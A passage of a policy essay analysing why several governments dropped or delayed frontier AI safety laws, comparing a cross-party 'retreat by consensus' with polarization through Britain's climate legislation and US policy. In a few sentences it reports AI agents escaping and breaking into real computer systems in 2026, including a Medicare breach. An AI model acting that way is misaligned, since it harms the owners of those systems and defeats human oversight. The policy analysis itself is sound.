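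Ritchie and colleagues describe Johnson differently. They say he wanted a more permissive regime for technology after Brexit and rebranded May's "agile" regulation as "pro-innovation". If they are right, the emphasis on safety in 2023 was a short exception to a policy that several prime ministers shared, and Labour needed little persuading to return to it.

But the weak economy explains why ministers wanted AI investment much better than it explains how often they talked about danger. Britain was already barely growing in 2023, when Sunak held the Bletchley summit. Burnham also warned about losing control of AI before the economy had recovered. In Ipsos' *Inflation concern rises to join immigration as the biggest issue facing Britain* (2026), published ten days before his warning, 67% of Britons expected the economy to get worse over the next year.

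Tight budgets explain this shift less well than weak growth does. A testing law costs the Treasury far less than a supercomputer, so a government short of money had some reason to prefer the law. In Britain's clearest cut to AI spending in 2024, Labour cancelled £1.3 billion of computing projects, while the safety institute's funding grew.

### Pressure from the United States

American pressure after Trump's election cannot have prompted the Action Plan or the Draghi report, because both originated before he was elected. Canada's AIDA had long been stuck in committee when it lapsed, two weeks before Trump took office.

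American pressure fits the delay to Britain's frontier bill better. Critch and Luke doubt that Labour was falling into line with Washington, and argue that the Action Plan already favoured light regulation. Their argument about the plan is good, but it applies less well to the bill, because ministers had promised both together and evidently thought a narrow frontier law was compatible with growth. The wish for growth therefore cannot by itself explain why they stopped pursuing the law. American pressure may well explain the delay of February 2025, but not the earlier one.

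The effect of American pressure is harder to judge in the EU. *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025) reported growing American pressure on the Commission to change its rules on AI and online platforms, three weeks before the Commission proposed to loosen the AI Act. Yet legislators delayed the high-risk rules, which also burdened European companies, and kept the frontier duties, which fall largely on American ones. If they had mainly wanted to please Trump, they would surely have delayed the frontier duties first.

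In 2026 the American government had more direct influence. Ritchie describes how it blocked people outside the United States from using Anthropic's Fable model after its release, and how the British government had no say. The block and the White House hold on AISI's early access that autumn made Jonathan Reynolds's fear of losing frontier models more credible, but both came too late to explain why Britain had no bill in 2025.

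### Lobbying and dependence on a few companies

If lobbying changed the rules, companies should have spent more and met officials more often before the changes, and the rules they disliked most should have been weakened most. The best records are in Brussels, where companies declare their lobbying budgets in an EU register. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two campaign groups critical of the industry, added up those declarations and found that the digital industry's annual spending rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025 (Agence Europe, *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*, 2025). Meta spent €10 million, and Microsoft and Apple €7 million each, according to Kroet.

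The companies also had good access to EU policymakers. They held 146 meetings with the Commission in the first half of 2025, more than one per working day, and 232 with members of the European Parliament, according to the same research, cited by Marinescu (2025) in *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation*. A narrower count in 2026, limited to large technology companies, found that they spent €73 million on lobbying, more than the banks, which came second with €66.7 million (Pisonero Hernández, 2026, *Tech giants top lobbying spending, shelling out €73 million*).

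These are large sums, but they paid for lobbying on every digital law, including those on data and online platforms. Spending also grew between 2021 and 2023, while the EU was writing the AI Act, so it rose both as the rules tightened and as they loosened.

The two campaign groups went further and claimed that the omnibus was largely the result of lobbying, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*. They compared its text with the industry's arguments and found that both claimed data protection holds back growth, especially in AI, according to the Centre's *EU Digital Omnibus reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies*. Lobbying could explain this match, but officials could also have read Draghi and agreed with him.

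Meta had the biggest lobbying budget and refused to sign the EU's code of practice for frontier developers, but the duties behind the code survived. Lobbying probably helped to delay the rules for high-risk AI, where large technology companies, small firms and several governments all wanted more time. It had much less effect on the frontier duties, where Meta had few allies and most of its competitors had signed the code.

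Britain does not make companies declare what they spend on lobbying, so the best evidence is the record of ministers' meetings. ControlAI's allies counted 314 meetings with industry and none with ControlAI. That is a striking imbalance, even though ControlAI is only one campaign group, but it doesn't show that any company asked ministers to drop the frontier bill.

Dependence can influence ministers without any lobbying. Cavanaugh and Singer wrote that AISI was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, and a minister might avoid a law for fear of losing that access. If dependence were decisive, governments with the smallest markets should be the least willing to regulate. The EU fits this pattern, since it has a huge market and kept its frontier rules. But Australia, with less than half of Britain's population, promised in November 2026 the compulsory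 evaluations that British ministers said they could not risk.

### Low salience among voters

Large majorities of British voters want AI regulation, and hardly any of them name AI as an important issue.

Ritchie, who wants a frontier regulator, cites three polls on regulation. In early 2025, 78% of the public thought the government should regulate AI. In December, 89% wanted a new independent AI regulator. In 2026, 85% thought the country needed stronger laws to make AI safe and secure. Even among the 16% who were most hopeful about AI, 79% wanted stronger laws.

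More specific proposals were popular too. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025), based on a poll it ran with YouGov, reports that 74% supported making AISI a regulator and 71% supported licensing. ControlAI campaigns for such measures, so its choice of questions deserves some caution. But YouGov also found, in an online poll of 1,287 UK adults, that 75% were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, though only 29% were very concerned.

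The polling company Ipsos measures salience every month with two open questions: "What would you say is the most important issue facing Britain today?" and "What do you see as other important issues facing Britain today?" Ipsos telephoned 1,004 adults for its *Issues Index January 2026* (2026). In answer to either question, 2% mentioned AI or technology, which is about 20 people and the same share as mentioned council tax. Immigration was mentioned by 41% and the economy by 34%. AI was still not among the top five issues in November, after a summer in which AI agents had escaped.

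#### How both results can be true

The polls measure different things. It is easy to agree that AI needs stronger laws, but naming AI as an important issue means thinking of it without a prompt, ahead of prices and hospitals. Support also shrinks when a proposal has an obvious cost. In YouGov's *How do Britons think AI will impact the UK?*, 47% supported a tax on AI and 20% opposed it. Support was between 55% and 58% among people who had voted Labour, Liberal Democrat or Green, compared with 38% among Conservative voters and 34% among Reform voters.

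"Regulation" can also mean many different things. In June 2026, Britain's Office for National Statistics asked 3,510 adults how AI could affect their own lives for the worse, and 81% chose difficulty in telling whether information is fake, 77% the use of their data without consent and 63% cybercrime (ONS, 2026). A government can address many of these worries with laws on deepfakes, privacy or online safety. Voters who hear about such a law may reasonably think ministers are regulating AI, and never learn that there is no duty to test frontier models.

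People also cannot punish a government for a decision they have not heard of. In Australia, a survey of 2,010 adults for Minderoo Foundation's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026) found that only 9% had heard of either the country's AI Safety Institute or its National AI Plan, in which ministers had dropped the ten guardrails.

In Europe, distrust of government may reduce the pressure further. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data on AI, draws on surveys from more than 30 countries. It reports that Southeast Asians trust their governments most to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical. People who want rules but doubt that politicians would write good ones have little reason to change their vote over the issue.

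Opposition parties therefore had more to gain from campaigning on other subjects. In Ipsos' *Issues Index July 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,003 adults, 78% of Reform UK supporters named immigration as an important issue, and a third of Green supporters named poverty or inequality. Since voters for every party favour stronger AI laws, a party does not stand out by supporting them.

The subject may still win votes. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass* reports a YouGov survey of 2,911 UK adults, carried out in partnership with the Minderoo Foundation, and five focus groups. The only argument it tested that appealed to both Green and Reform voters was that regulation could rein in the power of technology billionaires. Ritchie expects AI to be a major subject in doorstep conversations with voters by 2029 at the latest, but concedes that it is not yet the main one.

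Public concern about an issue can change quickly. The share of Britons who named pollution or climate change as an important issue in Ipsos polls fell from 40% in November 2021 to 5% in April 2026. The share naming AI could rise just as fast after a serious accident.

Voters gave AI safety low priority, which explains why governments could drop safety laws at little political risk. It does not explain why they wanted to, because ministers could have passed a short testing law just as easily. They were not following public opinion either. The ONS found that the share of adults who saw more risks than benefits in AI rose from 25% in August 2024 to 38% in June 2026, while Britain shelved its bill and Australia shelved its guardrails.

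### Honest revision

Ministers may have decided that the early proposals were premature or badly designed. If so, they should have named the faults, kept the parts that worked and published something better. They should also have changed their minds again if new evidence favoured rules.

The EU comes closest, because legislators postponed the duties that depended on overdue technical standards and kept the frontier duties, which already had a code of practice.

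Critics had found real faults in Canada's AIDA, but Mark Carney's government did not publish a corrected version. Australian officials reversed their view of existing law within about a year, and the Treasury's review of consumer law justified only part of that change.

British ministers had a legitimate reason to reconsider their bill. If AISI or a related body became a regulator, companies might share less with it for fear that it would use their disclosures against them. To address this, Ritchie proposes separate bodies with strict limits on what they tell each other, as in financial regulation. If Starmer's ministers had really concluded that their first design was flawed, they could have consulted on a similar proposal. Instead, they said for over a year that they were refining the bill, but published nothing.

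The incidents of summer 2026 also help test whether honest revision explains the governments' positions. Once agents were breaking into real computer systems, anyone who had opposed a law because the dangers were hypothetical had a reason to reconsider. Anthony Albanese reconsidered after the Medicare breach and promised a frontier law. Burnham's ministers accepted that the danger had grown, but they stopped arguing that a law was premature and argued instead that Britain would lose access to models if it passed one. In October, Breese found them still undecided about which risks the rules should address, which suggests some real uncertainty. Even so, their change of argument makes honest revision a weaker explanation for Britain than for the EU.

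### Why the results differed

The five explanations apply to some extent in every case, but the results depended heavily on what would happen if politicians did nothing. In Canada, AIDA lapsed when the parliamentary session ended, and doing nothing was enough to keep it from coming back. In Britain, doing nothing kept the frontier bill unpublished, so no member of Parliament had to vote against it. In the EU, doing nothing would have brought the high-risk duties into force in August 2026, so preventing that required a majority in the European Parliament and the agreement of the member states. The missing standards helped supporters of a delay win that majority for the high-risk rules, but they had no similar excuse for delaying the frontier duties, which had already applied for a year.

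The Liberals in Canada didn't have the votes to pass their bill alone, which is a decent excuse for its failure. Labor in Australia has no such excuse, because it could have turned its proposal into law with the Greens' votes.

Safety institutes survived because few people had a reason to oppose them. They impose no duties on companies, and Ritchie describes AISI's tests as a useful free service to developers. The institutes also cost far less than the computing power governments wanted to build. Cavanaugh and Singer credit AISI with attracting a British AI assurance industry of more than 12,500 jobs, so a minister interested only in growth could still support it. A law giving AISI the right to demand models lacked that commercial appeal.

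## Retreat by consensus compared with polarization

Government inaction left Britain without a frontier AI law, and no large party made that inaction politically damaging. In a retreat by consensus like this, nobody champions a policy, so governments enact nothing, and voters who object have no major rival party to turn to. Polarization, in which one party makes a policy its own and the other reverses it on taking office, is the more familiar danger to a lasting policy. Consensus is the worse danger for a country that has no law yet, but the two are closer in severity once a law exists.

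### How parties adopt or avoid an issue

In *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections* (1996), the political scientist John Petrocik argued that voters trust one party more than the other on particular problems, and that candidates try to make elections about the problems where their own party has the advantage. The more trusted party "owns" the issue and has a motive to promise laws on it and defend them, while its rival would rather talk about something else. If the rival can't avoid the issue, it may attack the owner's policy, and the two parties can end up with opposite positions that neither can easily give up.

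In *Issue Salience, Issue Ownership, and Issue-Based Vote Choice* (2008), a study of Canadian elections, Éric Bélanger and Bonnie Meguid found that a party's reputation on an issue affected people's votes only if they thought the issue was important. Very few Britons name AI as an important issue, so a party that adopted AI safety would win few votes by it at first.

Politicians can also keep a question off the agenda. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz pointed out that researchers who study only the decisions governments make miss the power to stop a question from coming up for decision. Matthew Crenson applied this idea to two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). East Chicago passed a clean air law in 1949, but Gary, where U.S. Steel dominated the economy, did not pass one until 1962. Crenson thought the company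 had hardly needed to lobby, because local politicians expected it to object. British ministers' fear of losing access to frontier models may have worked in a similar way, although Jonathan Reynolds eventually stated that fear in public, where opponents could answer him.

A law can create its own defenders by giving people money, jobs or legal rights that they then organise to keep, as Paul Pierson explained in *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993). But not every policy does this. Eric Patashnik followed several American reforms after they passed in *Reforms at Risk* (2008). Airline deregulation lasted, partly because it changed the industry so much that few companies could have returned to the old system. The 1986 tax reform removed many special tax breaks but left every industry free to lobby for new ones, and Congress gradually granted them.

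A frontier testing law would start with few defenders, because it would give each member of the public a little protection while placing a heavy burden on a handful of companies. Once in force, it might gain defenders over time, such as a regulator with legal duties, businesses that sell testing, and developers that already comply and want their competitors to do the same. Most of these groups would have nothing to defend if the law never passed.

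### An illustrative calculation

Suppose two parties alternate in office every five years for 20 years, and the party that favours a safety law governs first. For simplicity, assume that a government can pass or repeal the law on its first day. These numbers are illustrative.

| Pattern | Years in force if repeal is easy | If half of repeal attempts fail | If repeal is easy but a shock at the end of year 8 persuades both parties |
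|---|---|---|---|
| One party enacts, the other repeals | 10 | 15 on average | 17 |
| Consensus retreat | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Consensus support | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Under polarization, the law is in force for the ten years when its supporters govern. It also survives some of the other ten if repeal is difficult. If r is the chance that a hostile government manages to repeal it, then:

average years in force = 10 + 10 × (1 − r)

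When repeal always succeeds (r = 1), the average is 10 years. When it succeeds half the time (r = 0.5), the average is 15. If the hostile party governs first, there is no law to repeal for the first five years, and the average at r = 0.5 falls to 12.5. Making repeal harder does nothing for a country in consensus retreat, because it has no law to protect.

A shock, such as a serious accident, helps that country most, but how much it helps depends on when it comes. A shock at the end of year 3 leads to 17 years with a law, and one at the end of year 18 leads to only two. With a 5% chance of a shock each year, consensus retreat produces about 7 years of law on average, and with a 10% chance about 11. At an annual chance of roughly 8%, it matches the 10 years from simple polarization.

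The calculation makes waiting for a shock look better than it is. A law passed after an accident comes too late to prevent that accident, and the calculation counts every year equally, although later AI systems may be much more dangerous than earlier ones. Interest can also fade. Anthony Downs's *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) describes how public alarm about a problem tends to subside once people see how much they would have to give up to solve it. If the parties let the law lapse five years after the shock in the table, the result for consensus retreat falls from 12 years to 5.

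The polarization figure is also too generous, because ten years of law split into two periods are probably worth less than ten in a row. Companies can delay compliance until the next election, and a regulator loses its staff each time a period ends. Still, some years of law are better than none, and that is the argument for seeing polarization as the smaller danger.

### How Britain passed its Climate Change Act

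Climate policy is the best comparison because British parties went from avoiding the subject to competing over it and later fighting about it. Before 2006 they mostly avoided it, since climate measures could raise energy bills and burden businesses. Carter and Jacobs, in *Explaining Radical Policy Change*, call this a "passive consensus" to play safe and do little. The main parties treated frontier AI in much the same way.

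The campaign group Friends of the Earth helped to change this. Two of its campaigners drafted a climate bill in early 2005, and backbenchers from the three main parties introduced it that July. The campaign eventually had the support of 412 MPs, according to Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2025). (ControlAI's list had 44 in May 2026.)

David Cameron became Conservative leader that December and used climate policy to improve his party's image. In September 2006 he published a draft bill while Tony Blair's Labour government was still resisting a law. An aide to David Miliband, the environment secretary, remembered him saying that Labour could not be the only major party against the bill. The government announced its own bill in November.

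Carter and Jacobs call the new situation a "competitive consensus", in which each party tried to look greener than the others. This made action safer for ministers, because the opposition would criticise them for doing too little rather than too much. *From ‘greenest government ever’ to ‘get rid of all the green crap’* (Carter and Clements, 2015) similarly describes the environment in this period as a "valence" issue, one where parties share a goal and compete over who will achieve it.

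The parties competed on climate even though only about 5–10% of people named the environment as a major issue between mid-2007 and mid-2010. Carter and Jacobs attribute the competition to pressure from campaigners and to leaders who wanted a distinctive image. Jacobs was advising Gordon Brown on climate policy at the time, so he knew the participants but was hardly neutral. If they are right, a frontier AI law is harder to pass when few voters see AI as a major issue, but it is still possible. An opposition leader who wanted to look different could start a similar competition over AI before most voters asked for it.

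The Commons passed the bill at third reading on 28 October 2008 by 463 votes to 3, according to AEF's *Climate Bill to demand that international aviation emissions are ‘taken account of’* (2008). The parties were less united than that margin implies. The vote at second reading in June was 344 to 3, but the Labour MP Challen (2008), in *Official Opposition And Climate Change Bill [lords]*, a parliamentary motion, complained that far fewer than a third of Conservative MPs had voted in favour. In October, 131 Conservatives voted for the bill.

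The Act set a legally binding target for 2050, originally an 80% cut in greenhouse gas emissions. Governments must also set five-year limits on emissions, called "carbon budgets", twelve years ahead, and explain how they will meet them. An independent Climate Change Committee advises ministers and reports on their progress every year. It cannot overrule them, but an official told Carter and Jacobs that it was "a very effective sort of official lobby", because ministers felt they could not do less than it recommended.

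### When the agreement broke down

The agreement weakened long before the party leaders abandoned it. By 2012–13, sceptical Conservative MPs and right-wing newspapers were attacking climate policy, and Gillard (2016) warned of early signs of trouble. *From Green Crap to Net Zero* (Carter and Pearson, 2022) attributes the Conservatives' mixed record between 2015 and 2022 to divisions within the party and the competing political incentives its leaders faced.

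Formal support lasted longer. Parliament passed the first four carbon budgets almost unanimously, according to the Grantham Research Institute's *The Climate Change Act*. In 2019 Theresa May's Conservative government raised the 2050 target to net zero, meaning that Britain would remove as much greenhouse gas as it emitted. The BBC's *How the political consensus on climate change has shattered* reports that MPs approved the change without a vote.

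The Conservative front bench then moved away from the consensus in stages. In September 2023, two months after a by-election in Uxbridge, Rishi Sunak delayed or abandoned important climate policies. On 18 March 2025 his successor as party leader, Kemi Badenoch, said that net zero by 2050 was impossible without "bankrupting" the country. Evans (2025), in *Factcheck*, judged that she had "shattered the political consensus". In October she promised to repeal the Act. Reform UK, the party to her right, also wanted to drop the target. The cross-party agreement lasted about 15 years if it ended with Sunak's policy changes, or 17 if it ended with Badenoch's pledge to repeal the Act.

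The Commons vote on the seventh carbon budget in June 2026 split along party lines. The budget passed by 329 to 93. TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026) lists 264 Labour and 50 Liberal Democrat MPs in favour and none from either party against. All 85 Conservatives and all six Reform MPs who voted opposed it. The day before, the Lords had passed a motion of regret by 61 to 60, according to UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026), but this did not block the budget.

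On 27 November 2026 Badenoch made support for repeal a condition of standing as a Conservative candidate (Self, 2026, *Badenoch orders Tory candidates to sign ‘covenant’ on leaving ECHR*). The Conservative Party's *Candidates Covenant* requires candidates to adopt the policy "as their own" and allows the party to remove those who diverge from it, so a Conservative MP who changed their mind about climate law would now risk their career.

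The Act was still in force in early December, 18 years after it passed. Oxford's Smith School credits it with giving climate policy unusual stability over seven governments. It also constrained ministers who were losing enthusiasm. The High Court ruled in July 2022 and again in May 2024 that Conservative governments' plans for meeting carbon budgets were unlawful.

To repeal the Act, a government would have to pass a new one through both Houses. Badenoch would first need to win a general election, due by August 2029. Ward (2025), in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*, notes that her pledge depends on a Conservative majority. Former supporters of the Act have also objected, including May, who called the repeal plan a "retrograde step".

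This is good evidence that a law passed during a period of agreement can outlast the agreement. It is weaker evidence that the law creates enough defenders to survive indefinitely, because no government hostile to the Act has yet had a chance to repeal it.

### The American climate record

The United States is closer to the first row of the table. It joined the Paris climate agreement under Barack Obama, left under Donald Trump, rejoined under Joe Biden and left again in Trump's second term. Congress never passed an equivalent of Britain's Act, so presidents relied heavily on regulations that their successors could try to undo.

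Many of those regulations rested on a single 2009 finding by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), made after a 2007 Supreme Court ruling, that greenhouse gases endanger public health. On the first day of his second term, Trump ordered the agency to review this finding, according to Davis Polk. The EPA repealed it in February 2026, along with every federal greenhouse gas standard for vehicles. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program expects rules for other sectors to follow, since they rest on similar findings. Opponents have challenged the repeal in court, as Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026) explains.

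The finding had nevertheless lasted 16 years, including the whole of Trump's first term. An American agency that wants to reverse a rule has to publish its reasons, consider public comments (over 570,000 in this case) and defend itself against lawsuits. Polarization made the policy vulnerable, but these procedures delayed the repeal.

### American AI policy

American AI policy is better evidence that open conflict doesn't have to prevent legislation. In 2025 congressional Republicans tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reported that White House technology advisers supported the moratorium and that it was the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta. The House passed the moratorium as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate's milder version would only have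 kept states that regulated AI from using a new $500 million infrastructure fund, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove even this version. A Republican, Marsha Blackburn, and a Democrat, Maria Cantwell, co-sponsored the amendment, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Thom Tillis, a Republican, cast the only vote to keep the moratorium. Although the parties were almost unanimous on the AI clause, they split almost completely over the rest of the bill, which then passed by 51 to 50 in the Senate and 218 to 214 in the House, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*.

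The vote is weak evidence of senators' views on frontier safety. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reported that the Republicans who opposed the moratorium were worried about deepfakes, jobs and the rights of state governments. The vote also came after weeks of failed negotiation, when some senators who had wanted the moratorium had little to gain by voting for a measure that was going to fail.

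But states used the powers they kept to regulate frontier developers. In September 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December. Both governors are Democrats, but Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. In December 2025 Trump responded to the many state laws by ordering the Justice Department to challenge some of them in court.

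Neither state law required developers to submit models to government testers before release, a power Britain's AI Security Institute also lacked. But both laws bound frontier developers, and both passed under a hostile president. American states can legislate when the federal government will not, which partly explains the difference from Britain, where a single Commons majority controls nearly all the parliamentary time for new laws.

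### Which danger is easier to escape?

A retreat by consensus may be easier to reverse, because no party has built its identity on it. Australia is the best evidence for this. Labor had never campaigned against AI rules, so Albanese had no such campaign to repudiate when he promised a frontier law less than a year after dropping the guardrails. In Britain, Sunak also turned to safety quickly in 2023, as did Burnham in 2026. The Conservatives now make their candidates promise to support repealing the Climate Change Act, but no British party requires a similar promise to oppose frontier AI rules.

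Burnham's record is also a reason for doubt. His government changed its language after the summer of 2026 but still rejected a testing law. A party that has not committed itself against a policy can easily adopt it or keep ignoring it. Australia's reversal required a breach of its own systems, so it is better evidence that shocks end consensus retreats than that such retreats end on their own.

The opposite argument is that a consensus retreat lasts longer because no party gains by reopening the question. In Britain, the peers and backbenchers who kept asking for a law could not threaten to replace the government over it. Canada had not replaced AIDA almost two years after it lapsed. But two years is not a long time in lawmaking, and AI was improving fast enough to change what the parties stood to gain before another election.

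The EU complicates the comparison because it already had an AI law when it began to retreat. Large majorities in the European Parliament passed the AI Act and later delayed parts of it. Broad agreement at the start therefore did not protect the whole law, although the duties on frontier AI remained.

If one British party adopted AI safety as its own cause, its rival might adopt the opposite position, as happened with climate policy. But Britain has no frontier AI law for that rival to repeal, so for now polarization would threaten only the chance of future agreement. That chance has some value, particularly if more incidents are likely, but waiting for agreement means going without a law.

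The climate case suggests that parties could do better by competing over who has the stronger safety policy and passing a law before they divide. Cameron made this possible with the help of a popular campaign and a bill that was already drafted. AI campaigners have the support of far fewer MPs, and Alex Sobel's bill would ban superintelligence rather than require tests. A party leader who wanted to repeat Cameron's tactic could start with the narrower law that Labour promised in 2024, which Labour would find awkward to oppose.
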